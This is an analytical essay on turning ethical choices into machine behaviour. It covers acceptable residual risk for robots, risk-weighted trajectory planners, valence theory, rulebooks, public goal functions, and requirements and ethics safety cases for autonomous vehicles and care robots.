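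They give four reasons why a robot's values can't completely match human values. Not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so those who do may leave some views out. A short list of values leaves much open to interpretation, while a longer one is likely to contain conflicts. Values also change over time. And even if everyone agreed, developers might not be able to teach a robot all the exceptions and background assumptions that people take for granted. Closeness alone is also a poor test, because a robot that matches human values very closely could still do something unacceptable.

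Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall off the equipment however careful the designer is, but the designer can limit the height of the fall, soften the ground and remove sharp edges. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after such precautions residual risk. On this approach, the possibility that a robot will act against people's values is acceptable if the residual risk meets three conditions:

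- It is limited. Besides probability and severity, this depends on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small harms could add up.
- It is justified. This depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.
- The assessment can change. In the playground example, hotter summers have led to children burning themselves on equipment that people had considered safe.

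This test is more demanding than asking whether people accept a technology. People may accept a robot only because they lack information or have no alternative, and van Lier and colleagues don't count such acceptance as a justification. A warehouse could have a very low injury rate and still fail their test if all the remaining risk fell on temporary workers who couldn't refuse it.

They propose introducing robots in stages so that people can learn what to expect. People can usually anticipate what a dog might do and act accordingly, even though dogs don't share human values either. Developers would first make the robot reliable and ensure that its appearance doesn't mislead people about its abilities. Boston Dynamics' Atlas, for example, looks human but can stand up in ways no human can, so bystanders may misjudge how it will move. Experts would then decide where the robot may work. After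 that, it would learn in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, under several overseers, until the people there had agreed on the behaviours it may learn. It would enter private homes only after that agreement, and would have to stay within those boundaries. A monitoring team could remove a robot that malfunctioned, and insurance could compensate anyone it harmed.

Existing rules leave room for a proposal like this because, as van Lier and colleagues point out, they don't define "acceptable" risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, asks organisations to compare residual risk with a stated tolerance. The conditions van Lier and colleagues propose give more guidance but don't produce a figure for acceptable risk, so two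 people could agree on every fact about the warehouse and still disagree about whether its risk was justified.

Who the judges are therefore matters a great deal. Van Lier and colleagues would have a group decide where a robot may work, and it could include practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. The group would list what could go wrong, then approve the robot, reject it or ask for changes. It could also have the surroundings adapted to the robot, but van Lier and colleagues advise against this when people do the job better, because it can mean extra work and restrictions for staff. They leave open who would supervise the process and what laws would make anyone follow it. Until those questions are settled, a manufacturer could appoint a sympathetic group and call the result acceptable.

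The order of the stages creates another difficulty. Staff and patients in a hospital might all agree that medicines belong in a locked cupboard, and a robot that learned there could reasonably put away any tablets it found. In the older woman's flat, the same behaviour would take away tablets she is entitled to keep on her table. The proposal lets overseers update the agreed boundaries, but oversight remains with the organisation where the robot learned. The woman would get her tablets back only if the robot let her overrule it or somebody at the hospital agreed with her.

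## Writing ethical choices into the planning software

A hospital, a regulator or a manufacturer can decide how much risk a machine may impose, but the decision has no effect until somebody writes it in a form the machine's software can use. Researchers have worked on this most for cars, where that software is the planner.

Several times a second, a typical planner generates many candidate paths, each of which specifies where the car would be and how fast it would be travelling over the next few seconds. It rejects those that break a hard limit, gives each of the others a cost, and starts along the cheapest. Then it repeats the process with new data from the sensors. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* gives a general version of the task, which in simplified form is

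minimise J(u) subject to P(the car stays safe) ≥ 1 − ε

Here u is a path, J(u) is its cost and ε is a "user-specified risk tolerance".

Ethical commitments can enter at every stage. The value of ε sets how much risk is acceptable, and the definition of "safe" determines which harms count. The choice of candidates also matters, because a car can't mount the kerb for an ambulance if its software never generates a path across the pavement. The cost function determines what can justify additional risk. Suppose it adds 1 for each second of delay and 10 for passing within a metre of a cyclist. The car will pass within a metre whenever that saves more than 10 seconds. If the developer makes the metre a hard limit instead, no time saving can justify passing closer, but the car may follow the cyclist for miles.

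### Computing each person's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, described a planner designed to share risk fairly among road users. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the paper in 2023. For every candidate path, the planner computes a separate risk R for each road user it has detected and for the car itself:

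R = p·H

The first factor, p, is the probability of a collision. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. The planner then calculates how likely they are to end up in the same place as the car. The second factor, H, is the harm a collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is based on the probability of a serious injury, meaning one rated 3 or higher on a standard six-point scale.

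Harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h in the same direction, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit curves that convert this change into H, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

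The model leaves out property damage, age and sex. It is also meant to leave open whether death is worse than a life-long disabling injury, but it isn't neutral between the two. Two crashes with the same chance of serious injury get the same H, even if the victim is much more likely to die in one of them.

The planner also needs a single figure for each person on each path, so it uses the highest value that p·H reaches at any moment. Driving close beside a cyclist for four seconds therefore counts as no riskier than doing so for one second if the peak is the same.

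### Turning four principles into one cost

Geisslinger and colleagues express four principles for sharing risk as costs:

- J_B, for total risk, is the average of everyone's individual risk.
- J_E, for equality, is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- J_M, for the worst-off, is the greatest harm anybody could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
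- J_R, for responsibility, is a discount on the risks of people who helped create the danger. Each person has a responsibility r between 0 and 1, and the discount is r times that person's risk.

The planner combines them using weights w:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

In the cyclist example, position A exposes the cyclist to a risk of 4 serious injuries per ten million passes and the passenger to a risk of 1. Position B, further out, exposes them to risks of 2.5 and 3.5. A is better on total risk, because the average is 2.5 rather than 3, but B is better on equality, because the two risks differ by 1 rather than 3. If both principles have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, A scores 5.5 and B scores 4. The car chooses the lower score, so it moves out to B. It would stay in A only if equality had less than a quarter of the weight of total risk.

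The worst-off principle makes no difference here if the car's speed is the same in both positions, because either person could still be hit in either position and the principle ignores how likely that is. It mainly favours slower driving, and how strongly it does so depends on γ. If the greatest possible harm is 0.2, J_M is 0.2 when γ is 1, which is 800,000 times the average risk in position A. When γ is 10, J_M is about one ten-millionth, which is similar in size to the other terms. A developer could therefore give every principle the same weight and still let one of them dominate.

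Responsibility depends partly on traffic law. The planner computes where each road user could physically and lawfully go, using reachable sets, as the Munich verification software does. Someone who enters the car's path from outside that area gets a higher r, so the planner counts less of their risk. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping out just because they know the car will stop. Motorised road users also get a small r because their vehicles are heavy and dangerous.

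This principle, like the rules on blame in RSS, is least convincing for small children, because a model that does not account for age would discount a five-year-old's risk as much as a careless adult's. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

The preprint's formula also appears to contain a slip. It averages the risks in J_B but sums the discounts in J_R, so with two road users, an r above 0.5 would reward the car for endangering the responsible person, contrary to the paper's explicit aim. Averaging the discounts too would fix this.

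The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk, R_max, which works more like a limit. The planner sorts paths into four levels of validity and always chooses from the highest level available. If overtaking a cyclist exceeds R_max and staying behind doesn't, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds R_max, the planner chooses the one with the lowest risk cost. When there are valid paths, it adds costs for discomfort and slow progress to the risk cost, so a faster journey can still justify more risk, up to R_max. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for R_max.

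### What the simulations tested

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical version gave its principles equal weights, the selfish version minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard version ignored risk. According to a copy of the code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, each version has its own file of weights, so a developer can switch from the selfish version to the ethical one by loading a different file.

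Most of the risks were close to zero in all three versions, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical version exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less risk than the selfish version. The car's own risk was similar in both, although the researchers say some risk shifted to it. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

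The simulated accidents support the ethical version less clearly. Total harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish versions, which the researchers attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They chart the sizes of these effects but don't give percentages. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test.

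IEAI, the Munich university's institute for AI ethics, presents the study as an example of how ethics can become code. That describes the software fairly, but the selfish car is a weak baseline. The researchers didn't include a version that minimised only total risk, so their results can't show whether the equality and worst-off terms made any difference. Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the study doesn't establish whether the car makes reasonable progress.

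### Do the principles belong together?

Later in 2023, the same journal published Kirchmair and Paulo's two-page comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the published criticism, some of the principles have been taken out of context, and they can directly conflict.

The worst-off principle illustrates the complaint about context. Geisslinger and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basic institutions of a society. For Rawls, the worst-off are the people with the poorest life prospects under those institutions. In the planner, they are whoever might suffer the greatest harm in the next few seconds, who could be a wealthy cyclist. Rawls's arguments therefore don't automatically apply to a single manoeuvre. The principle might still be a good one for driving, but it would need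 its own justification.

The complaint about opposition is correct, since minimising total risk and equalising risk lead to different positions beside the cyclist. Equalising risk can even lead to a position that is worse for everyone. Suppose a third position, C, exposed both people to a risk of 6. The difference between their risks would be zero, so a planner that considered only equality would choose C, although both people would be safer in A or B.

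The original paper partly answers this objection. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle for distributing risk is enough, so they combine several. With total risk and equality weighted equally, C scores 6, which is worse than both other positions. It would do better than B only if equality had more than three times the weight of total risk. Combining the principles can therefore prevent the worst results of each, but only with suitable weights, and the paper doesn't recommend any. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to determine them, and planned to begin by studying what users prefer.

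### Claims, valences and profiles

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory separates three parts of the car's decision. Every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and the more a collision would hurt them, the stronger their claim. A valence is an extra weight that reflects what society finds acceptable, such as giving more protection to vulnerable road users. A moral profile is the rule the car uses when it can't satisfy every claim.

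In ordinary driving, the car measures how directly its path converges with another person's, rather than estimating that person's chance of injury. It then multiplies the result by a weight based on that person's valence and the passengers'. When every available action leads to a collision, the car estimates harm by multiplying the change in each person's speed by a constant for their vulnerability. It weights these estimates by the probability of each outcome to get h_i(a), the expected harm to person i from action a.

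Evans and colleagues propose three rules for choosing between such actions. The utilitarian one minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm, weighted by valence:

choose a to minimise Σ w_i·h_i(a)

The egalitarian rule adds another factor to each term, a variance that makes large disparities in harm count disproportionately.

The contractarian rule, which they also derive from Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. The car must also keep following the traffic code and must not endanger people who played no part in creating the situation, so it could never swerve onto the pavement. The rule would therefore exclude mounting the kerb as a last resort, which most respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation accepted.

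Another possible profile is the "risk-averse altruist" car, which would protect the person with the highest valence unless this put its own passenger at risk of death or severe injury. Evans and colleagues don't think any single profile can be a permanent solution, and expect people to revise profiles and valences as attitudes and laws change.

In the title *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, "without ethics" describes the machine. Evans and colleagues argue that computers manipulate numbers without understanding what they mean, and so can't deliberate about dignity or justice. On their view, the car only needs constraints that make people see its behaviour as minimally harmful, and moral responsibility stays with the people who design and deploy it. This position is reasonable, but the specification still contains ethical commitments, because developers who use the theory have to state whose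 claims are stronger and by how much. Most specifications require less than this.

Those statements could be hard to defend. Evans and colleagues mention age and gender as possible criteria for valences. They insist that a valence is not a measure of popularity, and give the example of protecting the most vulnerable road user unless that would kill a child. German law would not allow a car to use that exception when every option endangers human lives, because the exception weighs those lives by age.

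Evans and colleagues suggest fitting the ethical weights first, using selected dilemmas, and then fitting the weights for comfort and progress so that these don't cancel out the ethical ones. This creates a technical difficulty, because the ethical weights would also apply in normal driving, where people may want something different. Someone who would save a child instead of a passenger in a crash might not want the car to brake sharply whenever a child is on the pavement.

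### Ranking rules instead of adding costs

Weighted sums allow enough of one thing to outweigh another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) ranks rules by priority instead. Each rule in a rulebook has a violation measure, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. Zero means the car complies, and higher numbers mean worse violations. The priority order can be partial, so some pairs of rules may be unranked. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better.

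Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid lines. Avoiding collisions has priority over not crossing the line and not causing delay, but those two rules are not ranked against each other.

| Path | Impact speed | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 20 s |
| Overtake | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Overtake, leaving extra room | 0 | 1.5 m | 0 |
| Overtake and hit an oncoming car | 40 km/h | 1 m | 0 |

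The last path ranks below all the others because it breaks the most important rule. Overtaking with extra room ranks below ordinary overtaking because it goes further over the line and gains nothing under these rules. But the rulebook doesn't rank staying behind against overtaking, because each does better on a different unranked rule. The specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed were divided over the same conflict between law and convenience.

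Leaving the conflict open can be useful, because a weighted sum would always produce an answer and might hide that nobody had considered the question. Developers can complete a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of the same rank or adding a less important one. Censi and colleagues show that such changes can settle open comparisons without reversing existing preferences. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook for a whole country, and manufacturers could extend it without overriding it.

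### Goal functions set in public

The ethical goal functions that Reed and colleagues propose would take the choice of weights away from manufacturers. A public body would set the formula, and developers would compete to build cars that score well on it. Reed and colleagues explain that machine learning works well for tasks with many examples, such as recognising objects, but that explicit rules must supervise it in unusual situations. Those rules need a mathematical definition of good and bad behaviour, and traffic law supplies only part of it.

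The formula could count more than injuries. Reed and colleagues base it on a framework that also includes who acts, what kind of action it is and how it appears to others, over the whole course of events. For example, a formula based only on the final outcome would score two cars equally if both passed a cyclist without touching her, even if one frightened her by coming up fast from behind.

They suggest that an international body, perhaps within the UN's road safety forum, should design a common framework, and that national ministries should choose the values. Suppose one country counts an injury to a cyclist as 1.5 injuries to a passenger and its neighbour counts it as 2. Position A would have a weighted injury total of 7 in the first country and 9 in the second, compared with 7.25 and 8.5 for position B. A car crossing from the first country into the second would load the new function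 and switch from position A to position B, which gives cyclists more room.

Manufacturers could still offer sporty or comfortable cars within the limits of the function. Passengers could not change the function, though Geisslinger and colleagues consider user choice important and suggest that even individuals might want different ethical emphases. The public could try out a proposed function in simulations before it became law, and legislators could revise it after seeing how cars behaved. Reed and colleagues would apply the function to all driving, because it would be very difficult to define in advance which situations are exceptional enough to need it.

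The obvious weakness is that nobody had produced such a function when the proposal was written in 2021. The British draft principles come from the right kind of body, but they have no ranking or weights, so a planner couldn't optimise them. Optimisation also makes omissions more serious. If legislators forgot to include cyclists' fear, cars that passed cyclists alarmingly fast could get excellent scores, and developers would have a commercial reason to build them.

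### Four methods beside the cyclist

The table applies each method to positions A and B, using the invented risks as estimates of expected harm. Evans and colleagues devised their decision rules for unavoidable collisions, so using them here extends them beyond their original purpose.

| Method and setting | Position |
|---|---|
| Geisslinger's planner, total risk only | A |
| Geisslinger's planner, total risk and equality weighted equally | B |
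| Valence theory, utilitarian rule, equal valences | A |
| Valence theory, utilitarian rule, cyclist's valence twice the passenger's | B |
| Valence theory, contractarian rule, equal valences | B |
| Rulebook, each person's risk a separate unranked rule | No choice |
| Goal function, cyclist's injury counts 1.5 times | A |
| Goal function, cyclist's injury counts twice | B |

Developers using the first two methods can get either position by changing the settings, as can legislators using a goal function. In the rulebook, ranking the cyclist's risk first would lead to B, and ranking the passenger's first would lead to A. Choosing a method therefore doesn't settle how the car should pass, but it does affect which questions people have to answer. Legislators using a goal function might have to agree on how many injured passengers are as bad as one injured cyclist, while developers using a rulebook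 must decide whether either person's safety takes priority.

Equality and a high valence for the cyclist favour B for different reasons, so they can favour different options in other cases. Equality favours B because it narrows the gap between the two people's risks. It would favour B even if the cyclist were the safer of the two and B narrowed the gap only by increasing her risk. A high valence for the cyclist would never favour increasing her risk for its own sake.

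### What the weights mean

The weights set the rate at which the car trades one goal for another. If total risk and equality both have a weight of 1, the car accepts one more unit of average risk to reduce the average difference by one unit. Few people have an opinion about such trade-offs, so asking users to set the weights directly would probably produce arbitrary numbers. Showing people simulations of how the car would pass a cyclist under several settings, as Reed and colleagues suggest, seems more informative.

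Equal weights aren't a neutral starting point either. A developer could reasonably add the two people's risks instead of averaging them, and measure inequality by standard deviation instead of the difference. With equal weights, the total would then be 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 for position A and 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 for position B. The earlier preference for B becomes a tie, although the weights and risks are unchanged.

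Weights can also represent how much different people's reasons matter. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores each candidate path by how well it fits what different people care about, such as complying with regulations, and lets developers adjust how much each person's priorities count. This is easier to explain than a trade-off between average risk and inequality, but somebody must still decide how much a passenger's hurry matters compared with a cyclist's comfort.

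The terms behind the formulas also need definitions. Poszler, who helped design the Munich planner, proposes a decision model for hazardous traffic situations in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024) and lists value-laden terms that still need technical specification. Whoever defines those terms will make some of the ethical choices before anyone sets a weight.

### Whether the risk estimates can support them

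Even well-chosen weights can produce the wrong decision if the risk estimates are wrong. With total risk and equality weighted equally, the car prefers B as long as the passenger's risk there is below 4.5. The invented figure is 3.5, so underestimating the true risk by about a fifth could make the car choose wrongly. Errors of that size seem likely because such small risks are hard to measure.

If the software underestimates everybody's risk by half on every path, the principles of total risk and equality still favour the same positions. But the limit on acceptable risk becomes twice as permissive, because a path with a true risk of 7 is estimated at 3.5 and passes a limit of 4. Enforcing a limit therefore requires accurate absolute values, which are much harder to check than the proportions needed to compare paths.

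An error that affects one group is worse. If the sensors miss a wheelchair user, her risk doesn't enter the formula, so no weight can protect her. Geisslinger and colleagues include only the uncertainty about where other road users will go, not errors in detecting them or in controlling the car. They acknowledge that any bias in the risk model automatically affects the ethical decision.

When two paths differ by less than the likely error in the estimates, the car could ignore the weights and follow a simple default, such as giving the cyclist more room. That would make the car's behaviour more predictable, and the developer could explain the default to the public more easily than a choice based on a tiny difference between estimates.

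### Whether a ranking avoids the problem

Rulebooks seem to avoid exchange rates, because no amount of saved time can justify breaking a more important safety rule. This works well when a rule is clearly broken or satisfied, but in an open environment almost every action carries some risk. Suppose the top rule measures the probability of injury, which is 3.1 in ten million for overtaking and 3 in ten million for staying behind. The rulebook would make the car stay behind however long the queue became, because the rule about delay would matter only when two paths had exactly the same risk.

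Developers can fix this by counting only risks above some level as violations. If that level is 4, both paths comply and the software can use the rule about delay to choose between them. The level then serves the same purpose as R_max, and somebody has to choose it. Developers also have to decide how to measure violations, including whether crossing a line by one metre for ten seconds is worse than crossing it by two metres for one second.

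A ranking still has advantages over a weighted sum. It can guarantee that small conveniences never add up to outweigh a serious danger, and people can discuss whether safety should come before traffic law without understanding the numbers. It works well when one consideration clearly matters more, but less well in the cyclist example, because ranking either person's safety strictly first would let a tiny gain for that person justify a large increase in the other's risk. Merging their risks into one rule would avoid this, but that rule would need weights.

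### From simulation to real cars

Rulebooks appear to be the only one of the four methods that a company has reported using on real vehicles. Censi and colleagues write that nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, used them on its cars. They set out the mathematics and give examples, but don't measure whether the rulebooks made the cars safer or fairer.

The published results for Geisslinger's planner come from simulation. European Scientist reported that the team wanted to try it in real cars next. Tolksdorf and colleagues' 2026 work on other people's risk also relies on simulation. Evans and colleagues describe how to build valences into a planner but report no tests of the new version in their chapter. Reed and colleagues propose a process for writing goal functions but do not supply a function.

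The companies that run driverless taxis don't publish the weights in their planners, so outsiders can't tell whether those cars use anything similar. But a company could measure how much the choice of weights matters, without endangering anyone, by running two settings of the same planner on recordings of real drives and counting how often they produced noticeably different paths near a cyclist. If the paths differed once in 100,000 passes, improving the sensors would probably do more for cyclists than debating the weights. Road users would have good reason to ask who had chosen the setting if the paths differed in one pass out of ten.

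## Recording ethical choices in requirements and safety cases

Road users can find out who chose a planner's settings only if somebody kept a record. Some researchers therefore want developers to settle ethical questions in requirements and safety documents, which could leave the planner with ordinary engineering terms. For example, developers could require a car to stay at least 1.5 m from any cyclist it passes. The planner would need only that distance. In an accompanying note, developers would record who agreed to the requirement, which alternatives they rejected, and how much risk remains for the cyclist and the passenger. A regulator or a cyclists' group could read the note and object to it without studying the cost function.

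### From a risk criterion to a rule for the car

Salem and colleagues call their framework for this work the Risk Management Core. Developers start with knowledge of what causes accidents, a catalogue of traffic scenarios and a risk acceptance criterion. They also need a description of how the car should behave, which Salem and colleagues derive from stakeholders' expectations, especially traffic law. Developers then repeat the following steps:

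1. They search the scenarios for situations in which somebody could get hurt, and record them in a hazard log.
2. They estimate the probability and severity of the harm and compare the risk with the criterion.
3. If the risk is too high, they set a safety goal, work out how much the risk must fall and add requirements to achieve it.

The cycle ends when the remaining risk meets the criterion. Salem and colleagues divide that risk into two parts. If T is the behaviour that developers specified and H is all hazardous behaviour, the condition is

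f(T ∩ H) + f(H \ T) < r_acc

Here f converts behaviour into risk, and r_acc is the acceptable level of risk. f(T ∩ H) is the risk from a car that does what its developers specified, and f(H \ T) is the risk from a car that departs from the specification.

Their example is a junction with a pedestrian crossing, where German law requires drivers to let people cross. The developers specify that the car must stop for any pedestrian near the crossing, on the assumption that the person wants to use it. If someone steps into the road some way before the crossing, they don't count as near it, so a car that follows its specification perfectly keeps driving at its target speed.

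Salem and colleagues illustrate the risk assessment with an imagined fleet of 1,000 automated vans operating in Berlin for 22 hours a day. They assume that each van has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crossings, and that one in 3,000 of these is a fatal collision. The fleet would then kill one pedestrian a year in about 8 million hours of driving, or 1.25 deaths per ten million hours.

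The paper uses the criterion that automated vehicles must pose less risk than human drivers. Berlin recorded one pedestrian death at a crossing between 2006 and 2011, and the paper estimates that people drive about 359 million hours a year in the city. (It prints the annual mileage as 8.6 million km, but the estimate of hours requires 8.6 billion.) The human rate is therefore about 0.0046 deaths per ten million hours, and the vans' rate is roughly 270 times higher. A rate based on a single death is very uncertain, but that uncertainty is probably too small to explain the difference.

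The developers therefore set the goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users at crossings. They add a requirement that the car "reliably" detect whether a pedestrian intends to cross, using the traffic situation as well as the person's position. Salem and colleagues don't put a number on "reliably", but their figures imply that the new requirement would have to prevent all but about one in 270 of the deaths. Nobody could confirm this by counting deaths, because a fleet that matched the human rate would have one death in about 270 years.

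The example shows how developers can trace a rule about pedestrians back to a judgement about acceptable risk. However, Salem and colleagues take their criterion for acceptable risk from Germany's ethics commission, and they exclude the choice of criteria from their framework because it requires negotiation across society. They include a step for weighing different kinds of risk, but no method for doing it. Developers who apply the criterion to each hazard separately have to fix the problem at the crossing, but if they apply it to total risk, they could leave the problem in place and compensate by preventing enough rear-end collisions.

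### Looking for conflicts between values

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers look for such trade-offs deliberately. It defines a conflict as a situation in which no available action is clearly best for all of a car's goals, given the car's beliefs. Some conflicts exist only because those beliefs are wrong. For example, a car might brake for a pedestrian who is walking away from the road, and better sensors would remove the conflict between safety and progress.

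Their method begins with rough assumptions about what people value. Developers build a simplified model of how the car interacts with other road users, including everyone's goals, beliefs and possible actions. Software then searches the model for situations where these goals clash. The developers show these situations to the people concerned, perhaps as animations, and use their reactions to correct the assumptions and the model. They repeat the search until the model reflects what people expect.

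Suppose a car overtakes cyclists legally and leaves a gap it calculates to be safe, but the cyclists still feel intimidated. Showing them the same manoeuvre in different light and on different road surfaces might reveal that noise and splashing water bother them as much as the car's closeness. Developers could then give the car sensors that recognise signs of cyclists' discomfort, prohibit close overtaking, or let the journey take longer.

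Rakow and colleagues record the outcome in a Value-Aligned Operational Design Domain. It extends an ordinary operational design domain with a ranking of the goals the car may sacrifice for one another and conditions under which it must hand the decision to somebody else.

In the motorway example, the car may start trading emissions, journey time and smooth traffic flow against each other only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the delay will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. The proposed software would also explain the conflict to whoever takes over and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case nobody responds in time.

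These conditions specify when the car may decide for itself, but not what it should decide. The three goals are not ranked, so two cars could both comply while one saved fuel and the other saved time. This hardly matters for a motorway journey. One of the paper's suggestions is to check how often a car upholds a value, such as whether it puts the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance it drives. Safety would need a stricter test, because a car that gave cyclists enough room on only 51% of passes would satisfy a similar rule. Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned.

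Who takes over also matters, because a driver who is late for work may be a poor judge of how long to wait behind a cyclist. The proposal also allows a remote operator or an oversight system to take over, but the developer has to specify which.

### Rules with exceptions, and a program that checks them

Conflicts can also arise between written rules. Researchers have developed a rule language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, known as SLEEC, which is close enough to English for doctors and lawyers to read. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that". It can include a deadline, introduced by "within", and exceptions, introduced by "unless". For the robot in the older woman's flat, a developer might write:

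when TabletsFound and childPresent then MoveTabletsToShelf within 1 minute unless doseDue then AlertOwner

Words with a capital letter are events, and the others are conditions that the robot can measure. Another rule might protect the woman's wishes:

when TabletsFound and ownerWantsTabletsLeft then not MoveTabletsToShelf

Both rules are sensible, but the robot can't follow both if the child is there, no dose is due and the owner wants the tablets left on the table. A program can find this conflict by translating the rules into logic and searching for a case where obeying one rule means breaking another. It can also find rules that nobody could follow, because every situation that triggers them leads to a violation. People could spot this conflict by reading the rules, but a system with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs to compare.

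The program reports the conflict but can't determine which rule should give way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each rule to a goal to make that decision easier. For every ethical goal, developers record the principle behind it, such as autonomy, and its source, such as a data protection law. Software then generates the rules from the goals, so when two rules conflict, people can discuss their purposes as well as their wording.

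Silva Junior and colleagues tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health and adapts when the patient changes what it may record. The program found that two rules conflicted when a patient switched from full to partial tracking during outdoor monitoring. One required outdoor monitoring to stop, and the other required it to be under way within 300 seconds of starting.

The system's engineer then met with two requirements experts to resolve the conflict. The engineer said stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. The trial shows that the method can expose a conflict at the design stage and help people negotiate a solution. It was a single session with three people, and it doesn't show whether patients would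 have accepted the result.

### Ethics cases

Requirements cover particular situations, but a regulator also needs to judge whether the whole system is acceptable. In established industries, developers often support that judgement with a safety case. British offshore operators had to produce them after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. A safety case starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones and supports each with evidence, so a critic can identify which step seems wrong.

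*A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017) proposes adding an "ethics case", whose main claim is that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate where people will use it. Developers would support this claim by showing that their engineers followed professional codes of conduct, that the vehicle's intended ethics fit local laws and norms, and that its design follows those ethics closely enough.

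Developers would also have to state how they balanced risks, for example by reducing all of them similarly or concentrating on the worst. A company might accept more risk now because introducing automated cars early could save more lives later. Menon and Alexander require an explicit justification for that choice. They point out that companies have a strong commercial incentive to launch first, so a stated justification would be useful to a critic, who could ask whether saving lives was the company's real reason.

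*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024) provides a more detailed template. The template's main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose in its intended setting will be ethically acceptable, which the paper defines as nobody affected being able to reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. This definition comes from social contract theory, which holds that rules are justified if free and equal people could agree to them.

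The template uses four principles from medical ethics. Beneficence requires the system to benefit people, and non-maleficence requires it not to cause unjustified harm. Respect for autonomy requires it not to unduly restrict people's control over their lives. Justice requires a fair distribution of the benefits, risks and restrictions. Transparency supports these principles, because people can't assess claims about them without adequate information.

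Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The developers first list who might benefit and who might be harmed. Some of the entries could be:

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, stress, loss of privacy |
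| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, being filmed by the cars |
| Taxi drivers | None, unless they are compensated | Loss of work |

For each entry, the developers estimate how likely and significant the effect is, and plan how to monitor it. They also list restrictions on autonomy. For instance, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party, so the car should respond to reasons she would consider important.

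Developers then assess whether the distribution is fair. No group may bear only risks, so the service in the table would fail this test until taxi drivers received something in return, such as retraining. A group that gains very little must get more benefits or other compensation. Developers also check whether the service would worsen existing inequalities, for example by excluding disabled passengers or making poorer residents travel further for affordable transport.

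Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what remains, using reflective equilibrium, which Burton and colleagues proposed for judging borderline driving cases. They might approve the robotaxis on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse. Porter and colleagues recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep powerful participants from dominating the discussion.

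The template goes well beyond comparing crash rates, but it doesn't specify how much compensation is enough or how much risk is tolerable. Porter and colleagues list how to measure psychological harm, lost privacy and restricted autonomy among the unsolved problems. They had not yet applied the template to a real system, but planned to do that next.

### What the guidance standards ask for

Standards bodies have published more general advice. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes a process in which developers find out what affected people value, rank those values and turn them into requirements. BS 8611, a British guide for robot designers, extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical hazards, such as a robot that deceives people or makes them too dependent on it. ISO 39003, from 2023, lists ethical road-safety issues that designers of autonomous vehicles should consider, but gives no guidance on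 what the vehicles should decide.

A company that follows this advice will have asked useful questions and recorded its answers, but it still chooses those answers itself. Two manufacturers could follow all three documents and choose different distances for passing cyclists, such as 1 m and 2 m.

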